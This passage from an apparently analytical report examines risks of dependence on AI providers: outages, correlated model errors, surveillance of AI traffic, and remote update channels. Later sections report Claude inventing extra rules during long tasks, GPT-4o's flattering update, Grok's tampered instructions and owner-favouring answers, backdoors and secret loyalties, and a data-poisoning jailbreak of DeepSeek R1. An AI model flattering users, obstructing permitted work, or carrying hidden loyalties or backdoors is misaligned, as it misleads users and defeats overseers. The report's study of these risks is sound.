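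One per cent is deliberately high. An outage of 15 hours in a year is about 0.2% of the time, and a serious cloud company aims for less downtime than that. The same calculation works with a smaller number, but outages are less frequent.

### Three accidental outages

Shared components have failed several times recently, each time by accident.

| Date | Company | Duration | Reach | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
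| 10 June 2025 | OpenAI | Worst for about six hours | At the peak, roughly a third of ChatGPT requests failed | A routine update cut many of its AI servers off from the network |
| 19–20 October 2025 | Amazon's cloud | About 15 hours | Lloyds Bank, the British tax authority's website, the AI search engine Perplexity and many others | A software fault erased the network address of a database service in Virginia |
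| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic | Worst for about three hours | ChatGPT, Claude, X and many other sites | A database change produced an oversized file that crashed its traffic software |

A customer who paid for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could have kept working through the June outage by switching between them. In November, switching might not have helped, because ChatGPT and Claude both used Cloudflare and were disrupted at the same time. Lloyds customers in October could not have known that their bank's app relied on a data centre region in Virginia.

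All three outages ended within a day, unlike the June 2026 shutdown. They began with ordinary software changes, which may become more frequent. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reported that the Bank of England expects better AI to require financial firms to update their software more often, and warned that the updates could themselves cause disruption.

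### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

At its June meeting, the AI Consortium distinguished outages, which could spread through the financial system within minutes, from errors that many firms share, which spread slowly. Outages are easy to notice, but according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), shared errors may show up only when someone compares firms with one another.

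Shelby gives the example of a lender that starts lending to a new group of customers. Its credit model still scores every application on time and its uptime monitors detect no fault, but the scores grow steadily less accurate. Ten lenders in a country could have this problem without any outage to investigate.

Using different providers would protect against this if their models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether they do on more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards of exam-style questions and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

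Unsurprisingly, models from the same developer, or with the same underlying design, agreed on errors more often. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A hospital that picks the two best models available may therefore end up with two that fail on the same patients.

Some of the agreement may arise because a wrong answer can be nearly right, and good models will tend to choose it for good reasons. That would help explain why models converge, but it makes little difference to a patient who gets the same wrong answer from two models.

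A forecasting experiment reached a similar result by another method. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimate probabilities for 568 questions, and measured how closely their errors moved together, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The result was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The average barely changed after removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training, which left 414.

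At the average correlation of 0.77, a second and third model add little accuracy. Averaging three independent forecasters with errors of similar size cuts the variance of the error (its average squared size, if the forecasts aren't biased in either direction) by 67%. If the errors of each pair have correlation r, the variance falls to (1 + 2r)/3 of its original value, which is about 85% when r is 0.77. Averaging three models therefore cuts the variance by only 15%, about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters would.

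The paper compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, from earlier research on human crowds. I would not rely on that comparison. The outcome of a yes-or-no question is either 0 or 1, so two people who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. A fair test would give humans and models the same 568 questions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may differ, although the leaderboard result suggests that better models are not more diverse.

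A second provider is therefore good insurance against an outage at the first, and much poorer insurance against a shared mistake.

### A simulated compromise in the banking system

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) tries to estimate how much damage would follow if a supplier that many banks share were hacked. Leytes works at NICE Actimize, which sells software for detecting financial crime.

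The simulation has 60 invented AI vendors and 220 invented banks. The average bank uses about 11 vendors, and the busiest vendor serves 194 banks. The banks also owe one another money, through 1,400 links. An attacker compromises one vendor, and each simulated day three things can happen:

1. The compromise spreads to other vendors. Each vendor that shares a bank with a compromised one has a 10% chance of catching it, and each compromised vendor has an 18% chance of recovering.
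2. The compromised vendors' customers suffer. A bank may lose between 10% and 35% of its normal functioning at a time, with a higher chance if it relies more on AI.
3. A bank that has lost 40% or more passes losses to the banks it is linked with. A bank defaults when the incoming losses exceed about 94% of its required capital.

Leytes ran this 150 times, starting from vendors of different importance. These are the average results.

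| Vendor where the attack began | Vendors compromised at the peak | Banks impaired at the peak | Defaults | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 43 | 128 | 8.1 | $1.6 trillion |
| Middling | 22 | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
| Least important | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The most important vendors scored about three times as high on the model's measure of importance as middling ones, but compromising them caused losses about eight times as large. Compromising ten unimportant vendors at once impaired only about 27 banks and caused almost no losses. When vendors took twice as long to fix the problem, the average loss from an attack on a top vendor rose by 45%, to $2.3 trillion.

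The dollar figures mean very little because all the data are synthetic, and Leytes says none of the numbers is a forecast for a real institution. The finding that concentration is dangerous also results partly from Leytes's choice to generate a vendor market in which a few companies serve nearly everyone.

The results depend mostly on the assumed 10% chance of an attack spreading between vendors. An average vendor shares a bank with about 41 others, so once infected it infects about four more on the first day, and it takes five or six days to recover. Nearly any attack on a well-connected vendor therefore spreads through most of the market. But an intruder can't move between two software companies just because they have a customer in common. It needs shared code, shared logins or some other technical route, as Leytes acknowledges. Without the spread, an attack on a top vendor would still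 hurt that vendor's own customers, which could be most of the banks, but it wouldn't reach them through 43 vendors at once.

The simulation also treats an outage, a secretly altered model and a data theft as the same event, though a bank would notice an outage within minutes and might miss an altered model for months. The simulated banks can't switch to another vendor or hand the work back to staff, so their substitution time, in this report's terms, is longer than the whole simulation. The simulation therefore reasonably represents a bank with no fallback, but it is far too pessimistic about one that has practised working without its AI.

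The ordering still holds. A hit on one widely shared supplier does more harm than hits on many small ones, and slow repair increases the harm. If banks reported which vendors they use, supervisors could replace the invented map with a real one, as Leytes proposes.

### Where dependence is still shallow

Most banks could still trade, lend and make payments without a language model. In the British survey, 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, but only 2% had given them broad autonomy. Most agents make recommendations and a person decides. Fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions, 凤凰网 reported.

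Reliance is also uneven. In the British survey, the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of the systems and 62% of the most important ones. Losing a provider would therefore hit a few large institutions much harder than the average firm, which reduces the risk to small firms but not to the financial system. The gap between countries is even wider. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put AI use at more than half the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Countries with so little use are not yet dependent societies in the sense used here.

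British policy is to deepen this reliance. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) aims to move finance from isolated pilots to using AI across the whole sector. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said that keeping a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic, so the 2% figure will probably rise.

The biggest gap in the evidence is how long organisations would take to replace a model provider. Surveys record how many firms use a model and how many have a plan for leaving their supplier, but untested plans give only a guess at how long leaving would take. Hospitals and power companies have no count of providers like the one British regulators publish for finance. The experiments on shared errors used exam questions, CVs and forecasts, so it remains unknown how often two leading models would misread the same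 scan or emergency call. The Ernst & Young survey of civil servants measured how often they open an AI tool, but a threat model requires an estimate of how long their office could manage without it.

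## What could be learned by intercepting AI traffic at scale?

People notice an outage within minutes, but a hospital would probably never notice someone copying the notes it sends to an AI model. Encryption between the browser and the server keeps out strangers on the network, but the server decrypts the notes before the model reads them, so someone with access to the server could still copy them.

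An observer who can't decrypt AI traffic can still learn a little from it. Models send their answers a few words at a time, and Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that an observer could often guess the topic of a conversation from the size and timing of the packets. Several providers then added random padding to hide the pattern.

### What providers keep, and for how long

Anthropic used to offer some business customers zero data retention for its leading models, meaning it answered their requests without storing them. That changed on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company or its cloud partner keeps all prompts to these models and their outputs for 30 days. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

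Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company had also encountered real misuse in September 2025, when it detected a group it linked to the Chinese state using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic knew enough about the campaign to estimate that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, so a provider can evidently reconstruct much of what one customer is doing.

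By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. Automated systems scan them, and a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones. Each time a reviewer does so, it is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The legal exception matters more to a dependent society than the exception for flagged data, since the provider's home state makes the law.

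Business customers objected to the data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models and that regulated firms such as banks and healthcare providers struggled to adopt them. In September, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced its own way of monitoring for misuse without keeping prompts.

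Anthropic's change was narrower than that headline suggests. Its *Covered Models*, which lists models up to Fable 5.2 in November, still sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days. Eligible customers can have zero retention while the new system rolls out, but Anthropic may withdraw the option.

Courts can also make providers keep data longer. In May 2025, a US judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including output from chats that users had deleted. The order applied until late September and exempted customers with zero-retention agreements. A judge later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

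### Why a request reveals more than a message

People often tell a model things they would leave out of the email it helps them write. Suppose a trade official asks a model to make an offer of a 12% tariff sound final, and explains that the minister would accept 8%. The email to the other government mentions only the 12%, but anyone who intercepts the request also learns about the 8%.

Programmers paste error messages, configuration files and sometimes passwords into their prompts. An interceptor could learn from these which software a water company runs and which fault it hasn't fixed. People asking medical questions give their age, their symptoms and sometimes a fact they haven't told a doctor.

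AI agents expose even more, because they collect material themselves. A person who wants a contract summarised uploads the contract, whereas an agent with access to the shared drive may open forty files to find it. Fable 5.1 can work through Slack messages, operate a browser and run for days with little oversight. Willing points out that an organisation using such an agent may expose considerably more than it would through a chatbot.

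Many intercepted queries together can reveal information that no single query does. If three hundred hospital pharmacists ask in the same week what to substitute for the same missing drug, a foreign government reading their queries would learn of a national shortage, perhaps before the health ministry does.

### What it would cost to read a country's chats

Reading all of this would once have required an enormous staff. If 10 million people each have five exchanges a day with a model, and each exchange runs to about 750 words, the total is 37.5 billion words a day. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take more than 300,000 people working eight-hour days.

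A model can do the same job for a few thousand dollars. The estimate below uses Google's 2025 list price for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, which is $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, and 750 words make about 1,000 of them. Current small models may cost more or less, and the total would change in proportion.

| Task | Tokens per day | Cost per day |
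|---|---|---|
| Read 50 million exchanges | 50 billion | $5,000 |
| Read the sorting instructions each time (200 tokens) | 10 billion | $1,000 |
| Write a short label for each exchange (50 tokens) | 2.5 billion | $1,000 |
| Recheck the flagged 1% with a model that costs 50 times as much | 0.6 billion | $3,500 |
| Total | 63 billion | $10,500 |

That comes to about $3.8 million a year. If 200,000 people also ran agents that each processed 5 million tokens a day, the first reading alone would cost another $100,000 a day. But agents resend much of the same text at every step, and if 90% of it were repetition, a collector that skipped the repeats would pay only about $10,000 a day.

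Finding something rare in all this text is harder than reading it. Suppose 500 of the 50 million exchanges matter to an intelligence agency, and the cheap model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 500,000 exchanges, of which 450 matter. If the better model rechecked those with the same error rates, it would leave about 5,400, of which 405 matter. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 56 analysts. In practice the second model would probably remove fewer false alarms, since different models tend to make the same mistakes.

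Mass reading is therefore better suited to measuring trends, or to compiling everything a known official has asked, than to finding an unknown conspirator. The estimate also leaves out the main obstacle, getting the text. Providers already have it and run software that sorts it. Anthropic runs its safety classifiers on all incoming traffic, including traffic from customers with zero retention. Similar software could look for things other than misuse, but there is no public evidence that a government has ordered a provider to use it that way.

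### Compulsion under American law

The main American power to collect foreigners' communications through companies is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Once a year, a secret court approves the kinds of information the agencies may seek and the procedures they must follow. The agencies then choose foreign targets outside the United States and give companies identifiers, such as email addresses, to collect from. A company that receives a directive must comply or challenge it in the same court, according to Vladeck, an American law professor who advised Germany's data protection authorities.

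ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, reported 349,823 Section 702 targets in 2025, 20% more than in 2024 (*Annual Statistical Transparency Report*, 2026). It states that the agencies must choose each target individually and may not collect in bulk, so an agency could not lawfully use Section 702 to read all of a country's chats. But a target can be an organisation, and a foreign ministry is an obvious candidate.

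Congress let the law expire in June 2026, which has made little difference so far. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that the court had approved another year of collection in March, so agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. Clayton wants a quick renewal in case companies start refusing to comply. The government defends the law as useful, and McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it.

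The fight over renewal is mostly about Americans. Critics want agencies to get a warrant before they search the collected data for an American's messages, but that rule would not protect a Dutch patient whose notes an agency had collected. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* describes an unpublished ruling from March in which the court reportedly objected to search filters that bypassed required approvals and records.

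Criminal investigators use a different law, the CLOUD Act of 2018, which can require an American company to hand over a Dutch hospital's notes stored on its server in Frankfurt. The US Justice Department has defended the law as a remedy for slow cooperation between police forces. Downing, one of its senior officials, told a German audience that investigators who had to make a formal treaty request could wait months for messages linking a suspect to a crime.

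According to heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*, legal scholars at the University of Cologne, writing for the German interior ministry, reached the same conclusion as Haefner, that storing data in Europe does not put it out of reach of US authorities.

### How often American providers hand over text

Governments appear to have demanded little text from AI providers so far, judging by published figures. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for content, such as search warrants for what a user had typed, and disclosed content from 84 accounts. Content requests rose to 146 in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic received two content requests in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both.

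Companies can report national security demands only in ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249 accounts. Anthropic's most recent range, for 2024, was 0 to 99. Apple gave US agencies content from at least 75,500 accounts under foreign intelligence law in the first half of 2025, at least 300 times the top of OpenAI's range.

These figures are good evidence that agencies were not using legal demands to collect data from OpenAI on a large scale at the end of 2025. They are weaker evidence about AI traffic as a whole, because an agency that wanted a hospital's requests might serve its demand on the cloud company that hosts the model, and the demand would then be counted in that company's figures. The totals would also leave out anything an agency took without a company's help.

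### Compulsion under Chinese law, and DeepSeek

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and sets out much less procedure. It allows an intelligence agency that is working lawfully to require any organisation or citizen to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation," in China Justice Observer's translation. The law also obliges agencies to respect human rights and people's lawful interests, and Beijing denies that it makes companies collect data abroad in breach of local law. But Chinese companies have no equivalent of the American court in which to challenge a demand, and Beijing doesn't publish the number of demands. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often, if ever, Chinese agencies use the power against AI providers.

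DeepSeek, whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, stores its users' data in China, according to its privacy policy. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app that month. In April, South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, without their consent. An unnamed US official later told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus, but gave no public proof, so this remains an allegation. Users could avoid sending DeepSeek their data by running its published weights on their own machines.

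### Secret cooperation and insiders

A government can also reach users' data through a supplier that secretly works for it. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020, The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF cited internal intelligence histories in reporting that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. Its machines used weakened ciphers that American codebreakers could solve, while customers believed their messages were safe. In the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that US codebreakers read came from Crypto's machines. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, but the CIA continued the operation until 2018.

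Customers had grounds for suspicion long before then. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992 and held him for nine months, and an American newspaper published allegations about the company in 1995, but many governments kept buying its machines. The Soviet Union and China never bought them, so the Americans mostly read the messages of neutral countries and allies, including Italy and Spain. A threat model limited to providers based in hostile countries would have missed the operation.

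An AI provider would be an even better source than Crypto AG. American agencies had to intercept Crypto's customers' messages before they could decode them, whereas an AI provider's customers send readable text to its servers. An arrangement to copy that traffic would be harder to keep secret, though. Only a few people at Crypto knew who owned it, but copying a large provider's traffic would probably involve engineers there, a cloud company and equipment that other staff maintain. There is no public evidence that a leading AI provider has such an arrangement, but this is only mildly reassuring because Crypto's owners kept their secret for about fifty years.

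An insider can spy on users without the company's cooperation. According to US prosecutors, a Twitter engineer working for Saudi Arabia looked up private details of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. Logging every time an employee opens a conversation, as Anthropic does, defends directly against this kind of spying, but only if someone reviews the log.

### Theft

An outside attacker wants whatever the provider has stored, so much of the damage depends on how long the provider keeps data. Suppose an intruder spends ten days inside a provider that keeps logs for 30 days, and can read both the logs and the live traffic. The intruder leaves with 40 days of customers' text. With zero retention, the same intrusion yields only the ten days of live traffic, and a thief who reaches only the storage gets nothing. Chat histories in consumer accounts can go back years.

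In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories in plain text. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone else had already copied the data.

Systems built for legal access can also make theft easier. In 2024, American officials found that Chinese state hackers had broken into US telephone companies and reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. A provider that built a similar system for handing over chats would create the same kind of target.

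### What the safeguards close

Providers and their customers can reasonably reply that businesses need not use AI on consumer terms. They can negotiate contracts, refuse data retention, choose where the servers are located and use hardware that hides the data from its operator. But each measure protects against different routes of access.

| Safeguard | Compulsion by the home state | Secret cooperation or an insider | Outside theft |
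|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | No protection, because the law overrides them | Grounds to sue, if the customer finds out | Little protection |
| Zero retention | Removes past text, but not future requests | Removes past text, but not live traffic | Protects against theft from storage |
| Monitoring data in the customer's own storage | Agencies must go to the customer or its cloud company for stored text | Keeps provider staff out of stored text, but not live traffic | Moves the target to the customer's account |
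| Local server, American owner | Little or no protection | Little protection | Can keep traffic off foreign cables |
| Local server, local owner | Removes most direct legal demands from the home state | Depends on local staff | Depends on the owner's security |
| Confidential computing | Hinders demands on the cloud company; weaker against demands on the provider | Protects against remote snooping by cloud staff | Protects against most remote theft |

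Zero retention has exceptions that matter to a customer such as a hospital. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes from zero retention any data that passes through other companies' tools, and allows flagged content and data under legal hold to be kept. In the strictest mode of Amazon's service for renting models, described in AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon neither writes requests to lasting storage nor shares them with the model's developer. A demand for last month's text would therefore fail, but an order to start copying a particular customer's requests tomorrow could still succeed. Section 702 collection works this way, following a target from the moment the agency names it.

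Who owns a server matters more than where it is. According to an analysis on JD Supra, data that only non-Americans store outside the United States may fall outside Section 702 and come instead under Executive Order 12333, which governs American spying abroad. That order doesn't let an agency compel a company to help, so the agency would have to hack the server or tap its connections. The hospital would have exchanged a legal risk for a security risk, since a small local host may be easier to hack than Amazon.

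Confidential computing goes furthest, because it protects text while the model is processing it. The processor keeps its memory encrypted and gives the user a signed statement of which software is running. The user's device sends the request only if that software is on an approved list. The cloud company can then run the machine without being able to read the request. Apple has run some of its AI features on a similar principle since 2024, and publishes the software so outsiders can inspect it.

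The guarantee depends on the chip, and in October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed how to break it on current Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a cloud company has but a remote thief doesn't. The guarantee also covers only which software is running, not whether it is harmless. If a government ordered a provider to add a function that copies traffic, the signed statement would change, but this would protect users only if someone examined the new version before their devices accepted it.

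## What can a provider change through remote updates?

Someone who controls a model's updates can change its answers, which interception does not do. An update channel is any route by which a provider can change a model's behaviour after customers have adopted it. A hospital that tests a hosted model in January may be using a different one under the same name in March, because the provider can alter the model or the software around it without the hospital installing anything.

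### Five update channels

Providers have at least five update channels, and only one of them replaces the model's weights.

| Channel | What changes | How quickly it reaches users | What users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | The trained model itself | About a day to switch everyone over, after weeks or months of training | A new name, if the provider gives it one |
| Hidden instructions | Text that the provider places ahead of every conversation, known as the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Usually nothing |
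| Filters | Separate programs that check requests and answers | Minutes to hours | A refusal, or nothing if the provider quietly weakens the answer |
| Routing | Which model answers a request | From the next request | A notice, if the provider chooses to show one |
| Tools and agent software | What the model can search, open and run, and how much it remembers | When the customer's copy updates, often automatically | Sometimes a version number and release notes |

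A provider can greatly change how a model behaves by changing its filters and routing, without touching its weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has filters that pass requests about hacking, biology and a few other subjects to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic could move customers from one level of ability to the other by changing the filters.

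A provider could also use these channels to make a change for only one customer or country, because it knows which account each request comes from. Fable 5 already treats requests differently according to their subject.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

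OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

The new version did well in automated tests before the launch, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company relied on the test results and user feedback and launched it. None of its pre-launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI didn't announce the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle.

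By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made it clear that the updated model was too flattering. OpenAI needed two remote changes to fix this. That night it changed the model's hidden instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the flattering model for three to five days.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

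On 14 May 2025, someone changed the hidden instructions of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, and users noticed the same day. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok's developer, then called xAI, blamed an unauthorised change by someone who had bypassed its review process. Neowin reported that xAI did not disclose who was responsible. xAI promised stricter reviews and began publishing Grok's instructions so that outsiders could check them.

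Less than two months later, it happened again through an update to a separate piece of code. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, the update revived instructions that xAI had abandoned, and Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched off the account's replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

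Users caught both changes quickly because Grok posts in public and its answers were bizarre. The public would not see the effects of a hidden instruction that slightly altered the discharge letters of a few hospitals. Each hospital would see only its own letters, and patient confidentiality would stop the hospitals from comparing many of them.

### A limit that Anthropic hid from users

OpenAI's update was a mistake, and xAI said the same of the July change to Grok. Anthropic altered answers on purpose when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. It had set the model to give weaker help to anyone who seemed to be building the most advanced AI systems, for example by designing the software that trains them. These users were not notified, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Requests about hacking or biology did trigger a notice.

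*Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the methods included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal signals as it worked. Both are additional ways for a provider to make remote updates, and users cannot see either one.

Critics learned of the limit from a paragraph in Anthropic's 319-page system card, not from testing the model. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a tester who sent 1,000 typical requests would have had about a 26% chance of triggering it at least once, and would then have had to notice that the answer was worse than it should have been.

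Anthropic set the limit partly because it worried that faster AI development would let other companies build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that enforcing the ban with filters would avoid helping the people most willing to break it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026), Anthropic also told Fortune that the United States and its allies led in advanced chips, and that the safeguards kept adversaries from using Claude to erode that lead.

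The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible, but it kept the limit in place. Affected requests would openly go to Opus 4.8, and software that used the model would receive a reason for any refusal.

In November some users still suspected Claude of obstructing long machine-learning projects. An Anthropic executive denied training it to sabotage work, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). He said Claude was being too cautious, making up extra rules during a long task and following them after they stopped being useful. The explanation is plausible, and Anthropic had seen the same problem in its own work. But users could not check it, and they knew the company had once hidden a limit of this kind.

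A leading provider can weaken answers on a chosen subject without telling users, and when it restricted one subject, its reasons included its home state's strategic advantage. The provider and its home state decide which countries count as adversaries, and they can change their minds. The Pentagon had a related fear, that a supplier might alter a model during a war.

### Urgent repairs use the same channels

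Preventing providers from changing their models remotely would also stop them from fixing problems that way. Before releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier ones. It largely dealt with this by changing the hidden instructions in its chat app, which was much faster than retraining would have been, and planned to correct later models through training.

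Customers can protect themselves from unwanted changes by version pinning, which means requesting one fixed version of a model until they choose to switch. Software developers who rent models can often do this by requesting a dated version, but people who use a chat app usually can't.

Pinning also delays repairs. Suppose a model gives a wrong dose for a children's medicine in one of every 500 answers about it, and a hospital asks 100 such questions a day. If the provider corrects the fault within a day, but the hospital has pinned the old version and takes 30 days to test the new one, the hospital receives about six wrong answers during testing. Pinning would be the better choice if updates often introduced faults that took weeks to notice. A hospital can't know in advance which kind of update it will get, so it needs a fast process for accepting urgent repairs and a slower one for other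 updates.

A customer who pins a model version keeps the same weights, but the provider can still change its filters and the machines and software that run the model. In August 2025, faults in Anthropic's systems sent some requests to the wrong servers and made the answers worse, although the weights had not changed. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of requests to one of its models. Providers also retire old versions, typically with a few months' notice. A contract can give the customer the right to keep a version or return to it.

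### CrowdStrike and SolarWinds

Remote updates to ordinary software have already done serious damage, both by accident and by attack. In one accident, on 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a small file meant to help its software recognise new attack methods. The file referred to a 21st item of data, but the software supplied only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and many English GP surgeries lost access to patient records. Technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

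Many customers had set CrowdStrike's program to stay a version or two behind the latest release as a precaution. The setting didn't cover the files that specify what the program looks for, so a faulty one reached these customers too. A hospital that pins a model's weights but receives every new filter is similarly exposed to a faulty filter.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But the company sent such files quickly because attackers move quickly, and each hour of waiting would have left the other 99% without the new protection.

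Hackers broke into SolarWinds, an American company that sells a network management program called Orion, and hid malicious code in the Orion updates it sent out between March and June 2020. SolarWinds' digital signature marked the updates as genuine, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The code stayed inactive for up to two weeks before it contacted the hackers, who then chose whom to spy on. American officials counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the hackers went on to break into, about 0.6% of the customers who may have installed the code. FireEye, a security company and one of the victims, found the code in December 2020 during an investigation that began after someone registered a new device to an employee's login.

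| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | SolarWinds, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Accident | Attack |
| Reach | 8.5 million computers crashed | Up to 18,000 customers installed the code; hackers exploited about 109 |
| Time until someone noticed | Minutes | About nine months |
| Would a trial on a few customers have caught it? | Yes | Probably not, because the code stayed quiet at first |

AI updates are harder to check than ordinary software updates. A faulty model usually still answers, so its faults are harder to notice than a computer crash. OpenAI tested a GPT-4o update on a small group of users, who liked it, but later withdrew the update because it made the model too flattering. Once FireEye became suspicious, it could take apart a copy of the malicious SolarWinds update, but customers of a hosted model have no file to examine.

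### Sabotage, subversion and hidden loyalty

An attacker who reached an AI model's weights or training data could make the model less intelligent or more expensive to run, or could turn it against its users. Banerjee and Aarne consider the first, their narrow sense of sabotage, fairly easy to detect, because the model's test scores would fall. They divide the second, subversion, into three kinds:

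- **Systematic bias** affects every relevant answer, such as a steady slant towards one government's view. Testers can find it by asking many questions on sensitive subjects, though they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be.
- **A backdoor** needs a trigger, which could be a phrase or a sign that the model is working on a particular government's software. Until the trigger appears, the model passes every test.
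- **A secret loyalty** needs no particular trigger. The model works towards an attacker's goals in whatever situation it finds itself. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the ability to do this well but may soon acquire it.

A model can favour someone without an attacker making it do so. In July 2025, Grok 4 was searching the internet for Elon Musk's views when users asked for its opinion. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said the model had reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should match the views of the company or its owner, and that xAI had changed the instructions to stop this. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* seems to describe the same episode, in which a model consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. By xAI's account nobody had planned this, but a user who asked about a tax law would still have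 received a slanted answer.

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the attackers most likely to try to compromise a model, because states have the money, skill and motive. They rate insiders as moderately likely, and pay particular attention to senior executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. Because their advice is for the US government, they are mostly concerned with foreign attacks on American models. A Dutch or Brazilian ministry that uses an American model would have to add the US government and the provider itself to the list.

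### The experiment with 250 documents

Some attackers can tamper with a model without access to its provider, because models learn from enormous amounts of public text and anyone can publish text. Adding harmful material to a model's training data is called data poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek's R1 model later trained on, and that this let users get around the model's safety limits.

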